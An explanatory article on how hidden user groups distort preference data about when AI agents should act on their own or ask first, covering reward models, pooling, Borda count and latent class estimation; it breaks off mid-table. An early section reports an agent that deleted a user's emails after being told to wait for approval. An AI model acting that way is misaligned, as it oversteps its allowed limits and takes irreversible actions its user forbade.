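# Hidden user groups in preference data about how much AI agents should act or ask

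## Preference data about acting and asking

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages. There is no agreed definition; this one comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. A bad paragraph from a chatbot wastes a minute of the reader's time, but an agent might email that paragraph to a client. The developer of an agent therefore has to decide which steps it should take on its own and which it should ask the user about first.

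Suppose a user gives an agent access to an inbox and a calendar and types, "Tell Maria I can't make Thursday, and find another time." The agent reads the thread, finds a free hour on Friday morning and drafts a short reply proposing it. It can now send the reply, or show it to the user and wait. Sending it spares the user an interruption, which is much of the point of having an agent. But the agent may have picked the wrong Maria, or the user may have been keeping Friday free for a reason that isn't in the calendar. The mistake would then affect another person, and the message couldn't be taken back. Asking first gives the user a chance to catch the mistake, but it delays the reply by a few seconds, or by a whole night if the user has gone to bed, and by morning Maria may have filled her Friday.

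Agents have more reason to ask before some steps than others. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for how well agents remember such preferences, the agent's instructions single out steps that are irreversible, affect another person or spend money. Editing the user's own calendar entry does not count. The email to Maria meets two of the three criteria. Such steps may be rare. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its public API appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

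Deleting files raises the same problem. The April 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, describes a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes everything on it. That user never said how much the assistant should ask, but some users do give instructions and the agent still fails to follow them. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest deletions from her inbox and do nothing until she approved. It began deleting anyway, apparently because the rule had dropped out of the model's working memory (SmarterArticles, *AI Agents Overstep One in Five*, 2026). Better preference data would not have prevented this, because Yue had already stated her preference. Preference data matter when the user hasn't said how much to ask and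 the agent has to guess what people like this user want.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides the range between asking about everything and asking about nothing into five levels, based on what the user still has to do. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without the user's involvement. It illustrates all five levels with the same request, from a user who wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

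| Level | Role of the user | Who does the research | When the agent turns to the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and works; the agent offers search queries, summaries and code completions | Before carrying out anything it has suggested |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the work | Often; the user can also take over any step |
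| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works for long stretches | For the user's knowledge, preferences and sense of direction |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | When it gets stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Never; the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five roles, traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for undersea teleoperation and mentions the levels of driving automation as a related scale. The role names describe the user, but they are easy to misread because *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also reproduces a scale on which the AI is the "consultant". On that scale, a consultant is a system that takes part only when a human calls on it, which is nearly the reverse of the user role with the same name.

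Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Developers can have a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. If that is right, developers cannot use a benchmark score to choose the level, and it is natural to find out what people want.

The levels are a somewhat awkward measure of how much an agent should act or ask. Autonomy rises with each level, but conversation does not fall steadily. Feng and colleagues expect the most back-and-forth at level 2, since the user directs the work at level 1. Level 4, "approver", also leaves open which actions are consequential enough to need approval, which they concede an agent may find hard to determine, so two people who both choose it could have quite different agents in mind.

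### Four kinds of data

Act-or-ask data means any record of how much people want an agent to do before consulting them. It comes from comparisons, surveys, everyday use and settings, and each source can mislead in a different way.

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two versions of an agent's behaviour and picks one. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) uses pairs of whole trajectories, which are full records of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), a robotics paper, participants chose the robot path they preferred from each pair, six times per task. In an act-or-ask pair, the agent would send the reply to Maria at once in one version and wait for approval in the other. The reply should be worded identically in both, because otherwise a rater may just be choosing the better email.

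Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly how much an agent should do on its own. Respondents can rate an agent's decision to send something without checking first, or choose a level of autonomy for each of several tasks. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels that would fit on a questionnaire: the agent prepares material, suggests a change for review, or executes the change without further confirmation. Surveys are inexpensive to run and can cover tasks that no agent does yet. But respondents who choose "execute" don't experience the result, so their answers are guesses about how it would feel.

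Approvals and interruptions in deployed products involve real stakes, but it is less clear what they show about users' preferences. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its requests for permission to do something but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Either figure alone would give a badly wrong idea of how much say these users want. Interruptions are also hard to interpret, because users often interrupt for reasons other than wishing the agent had asked first. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, users were supplying missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent of them, and another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

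Finally, people can show their preferences by changing settings. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports 788 instances of settings and actions across 30 AI products, and its taxonomy includes a category for autonomy. In that category, a user can sort tasks into tiers, for instance by how reversible the consequences are, and let the agent act alone only in some tiers. Changing a setting takes effort, so a change is decent evidence of what the user wants. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. An unchanged setting is much weaker evidence, because the user may be content with it or may never have found it.

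### From choices to a reward model or a default

To get from these records to an agent's behaviour, a developer needs some link between what people want and what they choose. The usual link runs through utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome. Only differences in utility matter to a choice, so let u be the utility of acting minus the utility of asking, for one person and one task. If people chose perfectly, any u above zero would mean "act". They don't, and a logit model allows for this by making the chance of choosing "act" rise with u along an S-shaped curve:

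P(act) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Here P(act) is the chance that the person picks the version in which the agent acts, not the chance that the agent acts. The constant e is about 2.718. At u = 0, the person is indifferent and P(act) is one half. At u = 1, P(act) is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73 percent.

When applied to pairwise comparisons, the formula is called the Bradley–Terry model. Developers commonly use it to build a reward model, which is trained on human preferences and scores an AI system's behaviour during training. The reward model scores each trajectory, and the difference between the two scores in a pair replaces u in the formula. The developer adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices people made. Training then pushes the agent towards behaviour with high scores. *Aligning Agents via Planning* mentions two shorter methods that use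 the same pairs. One is to generate several trajectories and keep the one that scores best. The other is to adjust the agent directly on the comparisons with a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

If sending scores even slightly above asking, an agent that maximises the score will send every time, even for the 27 percent who picked "ask".

A developer can also change the product around the model to set a default, which is how an agent acts or asks when the user hasn't changed any settings. Claude Code used to need human approval before any action that modified code or systems, though users could grant standing permission for routine tasks, according to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*. In August 2026 Anthropic switched new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans to "auto mode", in which an automatic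 check allows most actions but blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Users who had pinned a different default kept it.

Anthropic based its case for the switch partly on safety tests and partly on that 97 percent approval rate, which it took as a sign that many users click reflexively. That interpretation is plausible, but the rate is a share of prompts, so a developer who sees five hundred prompts a week counts fifty times as much as one who sees ten. The rate also doesn't show whether the other 3 percent comes from occasional refusals by everyone or from a few people who read every line.

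Preference data are one of several inputs that shape whether an agent acts or asks. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains a small model to ask clarifying questions without preference labels, using simulated users whose true goals come from a benchmark. Developers also write rules. In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells them to ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity and to avoid needless check-ins on simple tasks. It also recommends imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message and choosing the best reply for the whole group, which treats users as a pooled population whether or not any data are involved.

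### Why the answers differ

Suppose 100 people each answer the question about Maria's email once, and 60 prefer that the agent send it. At least five quite different situations could produce this result.

The people may differ, with sixty wanting agents to act without checking with them and forty wanting to see everything first, whatever the task. Designers have considered both kinds of user. *PrefIx* (2026) includes one preference profile for a user who wants the agent to act without asking for confirmation and another for a user who wants to confirm every action. Researchers wrote those profiles, so they are not evidence that real users divide that way.

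Respondents may also disagree because they have different tasks in mind. If the question didn't name the recipient of a message, some may have pictured a note to a friend and others a message to an important client, and all hundred might have agreed if the recipient had been named. Oh and colleagues describe a developer who lets an agent edit test code freely but wants to review changes to the application itself. Without task labels, this one person's two answers look like a disagreement.

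People may also differ only on some tasks. For example, they might all be happy for the agent to move calendar entries but disagree about letting it message other people. Neither a ranking of users from cautious to bold nor a ranking of tasks from safe to risky would capture this, because the gap between two users depends on the task. Oh and colleagues' test environment simulates users of this kind. Each scenario has three personas, who differ in how far they want the agent to go on each task.

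Preferences can also change over time. The same developer might start also reviewing test edits after the agent has made repeated mistakes. In a study with 30 participants, Oh and colleagues found that trust fell sharply after the agent overstepped or fell short of the participant's wishes just once, even when the work itself was correct, and that returning to the preferred behaviour did not necessarily restore it. Users can also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among users with 750 sessions. Some of that gap may exist because people who dislike the product are unlikely to use it for that long.

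The last possibility is noise. Under the logit formula, a hundred people with identical preferences, all leaning slightly towards sending at u = 0.4, would also split about 60 to 40. People misread questions, get tired and click the nearer button, and these errors don't always cancel out. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue pushed testers towards "approve", and an analyst who took the log at face value would conclude that they preferred more autonomous agents.

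A taste difference is a difference in what people want. If one user has u = 1 for the email and another has u = −1, they choose "act" 73 and 27 percent of the time, respectively, and need different agents. A scale difference is a difference in how consistently people choose what they want, which the formula represents by multiplying u by a positive number. At u = 1, a careful user with a multiplier of 3 chooses "act" 95 percent of the time, and a distracted user with a multiplier of 0.2 does so 55 percent of the time. Both want the agent to send the email, and any positive multiplier would keep their rate of choosing "act" above 50 percent.

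In practice, mistakes can be hard to tell apart from preferences. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on learning what people want from robots, gives each feature of a choice its own multiplier, called "rationality". Setting a multiplier to zero represents a person who never attended to that feature. A respondent who failed to notice that an email was going to a client would then give the same answer as one who noticed and didn't care, even though only the second was expressing a preference. A developer who confuses the two may build a product for a group of careless readers or dismiss a real minority as error.

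Suppose 60 percent of answers choose sending over asking. If they come from a hundred people who all lean slightly towards sending, the average is a fair description of each person, and either default would do little harm. If sixty people firmly prefer sending and forty firmly prefer asking, the average describes none of them, and either default will be wrong for a large group. Both populations give the same overall result on a single question, so that result can't show which one a developer is dealing with.

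## Theory: what a pooled model learns from a divided population

Suppose 60 percent of users have a utility of −2 for an agent that acts without asking, and the other 40 percent have a utility of +2. By the logit formula, users at −2 choose "act" 11.9 percent of the time and users at +2 choose it 88.1 percent of the time. A developer who pools their answers gets an overall rate of

0.6 × 0.119 + 0.4 × 0.881 = 0.424

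A pooled model fits one set of preferences to everybody's data, so it needs a single utility that produces 42.4 percent. Solving the logit formula for u gives

u = ln(0.424/0.576) = −0.31

where ln is the natural logarithm. Someone with that utility is close to indifferent, leans slightly towards being asked and would still choose "act" two times in five. Nobody in this population is like that. Every user has a preference more than six times as strong, in one direction or the other. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the user that standard training constructs from such data "mythical".

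More data wouldn't help, because even a million answers would only make the estimate of −0.31 more precise. The narrow error bars might reassure the developer, and such a small estimate makes the default look unimportant, but either default would give a large group something 2 units worse than what they wanted.

### When the pooled model picks the wrong side

The users' average utility in that example is −0.4, so the pooled model at least gets the direction right. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that it can also get the direction wrong. In a version of the paper's example, 70 percent of users mildly prefer that the agent act (u = 1) and 30 percent strongly prefer that it ask (u = −5). The average utility is −0.8, which favours asking. But users choose "act" 51.4 percent of the time, so the pooled utility is 0.055, which slightly favours acting. If the minority's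 utility falls to −10, the average falls to −2.3, but the pooled utility falls only to 0.047.

This happens because the S-curve is flat at its ends. A user at −5 already chooses "ask" more than 99 percent of the time, so an even stronger preference would barely change the data. Aouad and colleagues prove more generally that when utility is linear in the options' features and the differences in those features are normally distributed, the pooled fit is proportional to a weighted average of users' preferences. Each user's weight is the average variance of that user's choices, so people who waver get much more weight than people who nearly always choose the same way.

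Whether this is unfair depends on what the −5 means. The respondent might suffer badly from a wrong email, or might have an ordinary preference but answer so carefully and consistently that the utility looks large. The second case would be a scale difference, and giving that respondent extra weight would be a mistake.

Aouad and colleagues propose fitting the reward model by counting only how often it picks the same side as the respondent. With enough data, this method recovers the correct order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, as in a bell curve. The 70/30 population isn't symmetric, and since a bare majority there chooses "act", the new method would get the sign wrong as well. In a simulation with AI personas calibrated to real people, where symmetry wasn't guaranteed, both methods usually matched the population's average preference. Standard reward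 learning disagreed with it 12 percent of the time and the new method 8 percent.

### Whether the middle suits anyone

An average preference that matches no user's own may still suit some users. Concluding that it suits nobody requires an extra assumption about how much people mind when an agent misses their ideal.

Suppose a developer must ship one default on a scale from 0 (the agent asks before everything) to 4 (it never asks), and two equally large groups of users have ideal levels of 0.5 and 3.5. If the harm to a user is the square of the distance from that user's ideal, the best single default is level 2, even though it is nobody's ideal. Level 2 is 1.5 away from both ideals, so the harm to every user is 2.25. Shipping one group's ideal would cause no harm to that group and a harm of 9 to each user in the other, for an average of 4.5.

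Now suppose people accept any level within 1 of their ideal and reject everything else. Level 2 then satisfies nobody, while either ideal satisfies half the users.

| Default level | Average squared loss | Average distance from ideal | Share of users within 1 of their ideal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0% |
| 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 50% |

If harm grows in proportion to distance from people's ideal, the three defaults tie. The groups are the same in every column, so finding two groups in the data isn't enough to determine whether a middle default is good. The result also depends on how much deviation people tolerate. If they accepted anything within 1.5 of their ideal, level 2 would satisfy everybody. Oh and colleagues found that trust fell sharply after a single overstep or shortfall, which fits a threshold better than a smooth curve but doesn't show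 where the threshold lies.

Krieger, Green and Umesh (1998) studied pooling in conjoint analysis, a method market researchers use to infer how much buyers value each feature of a product. They argued that pooling may be workable when everybody wants more of a feature, as with fuel economy, but could mislead for features such as colour or horsepower, where people want different things. Autonomy looks much more like horsepower. If a developer showed the two groups above an even spread of autonomy levels and fitted a pooled model with a single coefficient for autonomy, the coefficient would be zero, because the groups' preferences are opposite and equally strong. The developer might conclude that users don't care about autonomy, even though all of them do.

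Pooling can also produce a pattern that no individual shows. *Unobserved Heterogeneity as an Alternative Explanation for “Reversal” Effects in Behavioral Research* argues that in consumer experiments, a preference can appear to reverse between two conditions because the researchers have combined groups that don't reverse. Suppose half of an agent's users choose "act" 90 percent of the time for calendar changes and 55 percent for emails, while the other half choose it 45 percent of the time for calendar changes and 10 percent for emails. The pooled rates are 67.5 and 32.5 percent, so users appear to want the agent to act on calendar changes and ask about emails, even though half of them lean towards acting on both tasks and the other half towards asking on both.

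Yet "act on calendars, ask about emails" would be a rather good default here, because each group gets what it wants on the task where it has a strong preference and compromises only on the task where it is almost indifferent. So a pooled result can describe users inaccurately and still lead to a sensible product.

### The majority fallacy

The majority fallacy, an older warning from marketing, sounds similar but concerns competition between products. It goes back to Alfred Kuehn and Ralph Day's 1962 *Harvard Business Review* article *Strategy of Product Quality*. Smead and Finn (1979), in *Discovering the Majority Fallacy*, explain it with a soft-drink maker that tests three levels of sweetness and finds that most people like the middle one. If four established brands already sell a drink that sweet, the maker can hope for about 20 percent of the market at best by launching another, and it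 may do much better with a sweeter or tarter drink.

Smead and Finn turned this into a classroom game in which teams of students placed brands on a map of consumer tastes. In the third round, one team moved to the least dense part of the map and captured a large share of the market.

The averaging in the soft-drink case is correct, because most people do like the middle level. The mistake is to ignore the competition. The same applies to the 60/40 population. If four agents already ask by default, a fifth that also asks would get about 12 percent of users, assuming the five split the 60 percent evenly. An agent that acts by default could have the other 40 percent to itself. A developer with no competitors lacks this reason to serve the minority, so the majority fallacy is a weak argument against pooling itself. It is more useful for showing that the best default for one company may depend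 on what other companies offer.

### Three behaviours and the Borda count

So far the agent has chosen between two options or along a single scale. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a pooled reward model learns when it ranks any number of options. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the model. A respondent's identity is hidden context if the developer trains on anonymous answers, and so is the task the respondent had in mind if nobody recorded it.

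They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks the options by Borda count, which is an option's average chance of winning a comparison against the other options. (The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.) The proof uses the fact that the standard fitting method picks scores so that each option's predicted average win rate matches the observed one. Since each option has only one score, an option that wins more often overall must get a higher score.

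Suppose the agent can handle the email to Maria in three ways: send a reply, draft a reply and show it to the user, or ask what to write before doing anything. The numbers below are from an example in Siththaranjan and colleagues' proofs, with these behaviours in place of their abstract options. Suppose 100 users rank the three behaviours as follows.

| Number of users | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
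| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | Send | Draft | Ask |
| 30 | Draft | Ask | Send |
| 10 | Ask | Draft | Send |

"Send" beats each of the other behaviours by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60 percent. "Draft" wins 40 percent of comparisons with "send" and 90 percent with "ask", so it averages 65 percent. "Ask" averages 25 percent. The reward model therefore scores drafting highest, although a clear majority would rather have the agent send.

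This is arguably a good result. Drafting is everyone's first or second choice, while sending is the last choice of 40 people. A committee choosing a default for all 100 users might well settle on drafting too, without assuming that they all share the same preferences.

The comparisons don't show whether the compromise is worth it. Suppose the 60 users who like sending value it at 10, drafting at 3 and asking at 2. The 30 who like drafting value sending at 0, drafting at 3 and asking at 2, and the remaining 10 value them at 0, 1 and 2. Average utility is 6 for sending and 2.8 for drafting, and the compromise lowers the majority's utility from 10 to 3. If the 60 valued sending at 4 instead, nobody's ranking would change, but the average for sending would drop to 2.4 and drafting would become the better choice. If people always choose the option they prefer, both populations give the same data.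 The comparisons also don't show whether a second choice is acceptable. The 60 prefer drafting to asking, but they might stop using an agent that did either.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. Their proof needs only two options and assumes that people choose without error. In one population, half the users gain 3 from the agent acting and half lose 1. In another, half gain 1 and half lose 3. Acting is better on average in the first population and worse in the second, but both split 50–50. With logit noise, the populations would choose "act" 61 and 39 percent of the time, and a developer could tell them apart. Noise helps because people with weak preferences make more mistakes, which reveals something about how strongly they feel.

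Average utility isn't obviously the right target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

Under the Borda count, the winner can also depend on which behaviours are compared. If the developer drops "ask" from the example, "send" becomes the winner, beating "draft" 60 to 40, though no user has changed their mind. Users can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If 11 of the 60 users who want the agent to send falsely claimed to prefer "ask" to "draft", "draft" would fall to 59.5 percent and "send" would win.

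Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking and average utility agree if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each option. That is plausible for random slips but much less so for act-or-ask preferences, because people probably disagree more about an agent sending an email than about it drafting one.

### Training a reward model to show disagreement

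Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose distributional preference learning, a way to detect hidden context. The reward model gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and another spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. Training adjusts the distributions to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. If users agree about calendar changes but split over emails, sending an email should end up with a wider distribution than changing the calendar. The method also yields r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses rather than from hidden context.

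They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot comparisons in which raters judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. The prompts tended to reveal which criterion applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then trained reward models on the helpfulness labels, on the harmlessness labels and on a mixture of the two that didn't indicate which criterion each label reflected. In the version with a mean and a variance, the method detected the split, with an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture.

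The ten-score version also helped with prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 percent of these prompts. Using the ten-score version to judge each answer by the bottom end of its distribution (the 1st percentile), which penalises answers that do badly by either criterion, reduced that figure to 13.4 percent. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was then 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model.

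This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers had deliberately mixed two criteria, and the split was between criteria, not groups of people. They also had single-criterion data for comparison. A developer who gets an r² of 0.6 from pooled act-or-ask data lacks such a baseline and can't easily tell whether 0.6 is low. A wide distribution for "send the email" would show that people's answers conflict, but not how many groups there are or who belongs to them.

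### How much users can lose on average

Gölz and colleagues use distortion to measure how badly a training method can do. Distortion is the highest average utility that any single policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population where that ratio is largest. A policy here is a behaviour or a random mix of behaviours. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while 2 means that users might get only half the average utility that was possible.

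The results rest on several assumptions. Each user's utility for each behaviour lies between 0 and 1. Each user follows a logit model with the same multiplier for consistency, β. The developer has unlimited comparisons but only one from each user. Under these assumptions, when there are many behaviours to choose from, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

For a standard reward model, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit equal to the square of this number. Here are both numbers for a few values of β.

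| β | Chance of choosing the better option when utilities differ by 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for a standard reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, for the same reason as before. Errors reveal how strongly people feel, and reliable choosers make few of them.

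The proof of the lower limit uses a population with two groups. When β is 5, about 20 percent of users value asking first at 1 and every other behaviour at 0. The other 80 percent value asking at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every pair of behaviours then splits almost exactly 50–50, because the minority's strong preference for asking balances the majority's weak preference against it. Asking has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08, but no method can detect this difference from one answer per user. If there are many behaviours, any such method will almost certainly choose one with lower average utility than asking.

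When "act" and "ask" are the only options, the guarantee can't be that bad, because choosing between them by coin flip already achieves at least half of the best average, though few people would want an agent that chose at random. All of these figures are worst cases over hypothetical populations, not estimates of what real users lose.

Standard training looks worse once Gölz and colleagues limit how far the model may move from its original behaviour, as real training does. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing the comparison pairs it has no upper limit. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, has the lowest possible distortion in all these cases. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the example with three behaviours and no limit on movement, it would choose "send", which wins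 both of its contests 60 to 40. But 40 users like "send" least, so a method can have the best guarantee for average utility and still fail to choose an acceptable compromise.

Distortion also misses the kind of harm in the 60/40 example. The pooled model there favours asking, which is the best single default, so there is no distortion even though 40 percent of users get the opposite of what they want. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a simple example. Two types of user are equally common, and each values its own favourite response at 1 and the other type's favourite at 0. Any policy that treats all users the same gives an average utility of one half, while a system that knows each user's type can give everyone their favourite and reach 1.

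Brodkey and colleagues extend Nash learning to account for groups, which may overlap, and prove that the same limit on distortion then holds for every group at once. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. But the developer has to list the groups before training and know which ones each user belongs to. User classes don't come with labels, so the developer would have to estimate them from people's choices.

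## How latent class and mixed logit models look for groups

In the 60/40 example, every user's utility for acting is either −2 or +2. If the developer asked each user about five similar emails instead of one, about 53 percent of users would give the same answer all five times. If every user had the pooled utility of −0.31, only about 8 percent would. In both cases, about 42 percent of all answers would be "act".

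Latent class logit and mixed logit use this kind of consistency to look for differences between people. Both work best with panel data, which contain several choices from each person, linked by an identifier. A latent class logit assumes a small number of user classes, each with its own coefficients, the numbers that convert the features of a choice into utility. A mixed logit lets the coefficients vary from person to person according to a probability distribution, such as a bell curve.

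### The latent class likelihood

An analyst fits either model by looking for the values that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. That probability is the likelihood. In a latent class logit, the likelihood of everything person n chose is

P_n = Σ_c s_c × Π_t L_nt(β_c)

Here s_c is the share of people in class c, and β_c is that class's set of coefficients. L_nt(β_c) is the probability that someone with those coefficients would choose what person n chose in situation t. Π multiplies over the person's choices, and Σ adds over the classes. With two options, L comes from the S-shaped formula used so far. With more than two, L is e raised to the utility of the chosen option, divided by the sum of e raised to the utility of each option.

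Someone in the asking class would answer "ask" four times and then "act" once with probability 0.881⁴ × 0.119 = 0.072, and someone in the acting class would do so with probability 0.119⁴ × 0.881 = 0.00018. Weighting these by the class shares gives 0.6 × 0.072 + 0.4 × 0.00018 = 0.043. The analyst does this calculation for every user's answers, adds up the logarithms and adjusts the shares and coefficients to maximize the total.

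The analyst has to multiply before averaging because a person stays in the same class from one question to the next. If the analyst averaged over the classes separately for each answer, every "ask" would have a probability of 0.576 no matter who gave it, and the model would be the same as the pooled one.

The formula also assumes that a person's choices are independent once the class is known. Greene and Hensher (2002), in *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, say this may be a strong assumption when people answer several survey questions in a row. The assumption is probably wrong for long sessions with an agent, since Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command less often after they had seen many prompts. The model could assign a tired user who approves many prompts in a row to the class that prefers agents to act.

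### Which class a person belongs to

Once the analyst has estimates of the shares and coefficients, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior class probability, the probability that a person belongs to a class given that person's choices:

P(class c | choices of person n) = s_c × Π_t L_nt(β_c) / P_n

In the 60/40 example, a user who has answered nothing has a 0.60 probability of being in the asking class. After one "ask", this rises to

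(0.6 × 0.881) / (0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119) = 0.92

| Answers so far | Probability of being in the asking class |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.60 |
| One "ask" | 0.92 |
| One "act" | 0.17 |
| One "ask" and one "act" | 0.60 |
| Four "asks" and one "act" | 0.998 |

Each "ask" multiplies the odds by 0.881/0.119, or about 7.4, and each "act" divides them by the same number, so one of each leaves the probability unchanged.

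Five answers are enough here only because the preferences are so strong. If the classes had utilities of −0.5 and +0.5, one "ask" would raise the probability to 0.71, and four "asks" and one "act" would raise it to 0.87. The calculation also assumes that the classes are real, and a posterior of 0.998 is not evidence that they are.

Analysts can also use what they know about people before seeing any of their choices. Greene and Hensher let each person's class shares depend on observed characteristics, or covariates, through another logit formula:

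s_nc = e^(θ_c·z_n) / Σ_k e^(θ_k·z_n)

Here z_n lists the person's characteristics and θ_c measures how strongly each one predicts membership in class c. The analyst fixes θ at zero for one class, because only differences in θ between classes affect the membership probabilities.

Suppose experience with agents predicts class membership, so that new users have a 30 percent chance of being in the acting class and experienced users have a 50 percent chance. After one "ask" choice, the probability of being in the asking class is 95 percent for a new user and 88 percent for an experienced one. After four "ask" choices and one "act" choice, it is above 99 percent for both. Covariates such as experience therefore matter most for people who have made few or no choices, who are also the people for whom a developer most needs a default.

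### Fitting the classes with the EM algorithm

This model is hard to fit because the analyst starts out knowing neither who is in each class nor the coefficients. Knowing the memberships would reduce the estimation to one ordinary logit per class, and knowing the coefficients would make the memberships easy to work out. Software can search for all the values at once, but Train (2009) explains in *EM Algorithms* that with many parameters such a search can get stuck taking tiny steps or keep jumping over the best values.

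The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between the two easy problems instead. Train (2008), in *EM algorithms for nonparametric estimation of mixing distributions*, gives these steps for a latent class logit:

1. Choose starting shares and coefficients. Train begins with equal shares, divides the sample into as many parts as there are classes and fits a logit to each part.
2. Use the current values to calculate every person's posterior class probabilities.
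3. Set each class's share to the average posterior probability of that class.
4. For each class, fit an ordinary logit to everybody's choices, weighting each person by the probability of belonging to that class.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the values barely change.

The algorithm weights each user by their posterior probability of belonging to each class, rather than assigning them to one. A user with a 0.92 probability of belonging to the asking class counts as 0.92 of a person when the analyst fits that class and 0.08 when fitting the acting class. If the model includes covariates, step 3 becomes a logit that predicts the posterior probabilities from users' characteristics.

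Here is how the algorithm performs on the expected answers of 1,000 users from the 60/40 population, with five questions per user. The starting values are deliberately poor.

| Round | Utility of acting, asking class | Utility of acting, other class | Share in asking class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | −0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | −1.56 | 1.13 | 57% |
| 2 | −2.05 | 1.80 | 58% |
| 3 | −2.04 | 1.93 | 59% |
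| True values | −2.00 | 2.00 | 60% |

The classes must start with different coefficients. If both started at −0.31, everyone's posterior probabilities would equal the starting shares, step 4 would return the same coefficient for both classes, and the estimates would never change.

With real data, the algorithm may climb to one peak in the likelihood when there is a higher one elsewhere. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) compares two ways of writing the same latent class model. The two should fit any dataset equally well, so according to the paper, a difference in fit means that the searches ended on different peaks, which is common with these models. The usual precaution is to run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the best result. The numbering of the classes is also arbitrary, so "class 1" in one run may be "class 2" in the next.

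### The mixed logit likelihood

In a mixed logit, the weighted sum over classes becomes an integral over all possible coefficients:

P_n = ∫ [Π_t L_nt(β)] f(β) dβ

The function f, which statisticians call the mixing distribution, describes how common each set of coefficients β is in the population. The analyst calculates how likely person n's choices would be under every possible set of coefficients, then averages the results, giving more weight to common sets. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, treat latent class logit as the special case in which β can take only a limited number of values, though many authors use "mixed logit" only for continuous distributions.

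The integral rarely has an exact solution, so analysts approximate it by simulation. The software draws many sets of coefficients from f, calculates the probability of the person's choices under each draw and takes the average. This average is the simulated likelihood, which the analyst raises by adjusting the mean and spread of f.

Suppose a user answers "ask", "ask", "act", and the software makes only four draws of u, the utility of acting.

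| Draw of u | Probability of "ask", "ask", "act" | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 0.043 | 18% |
| −1 | 0.144 | 59% |
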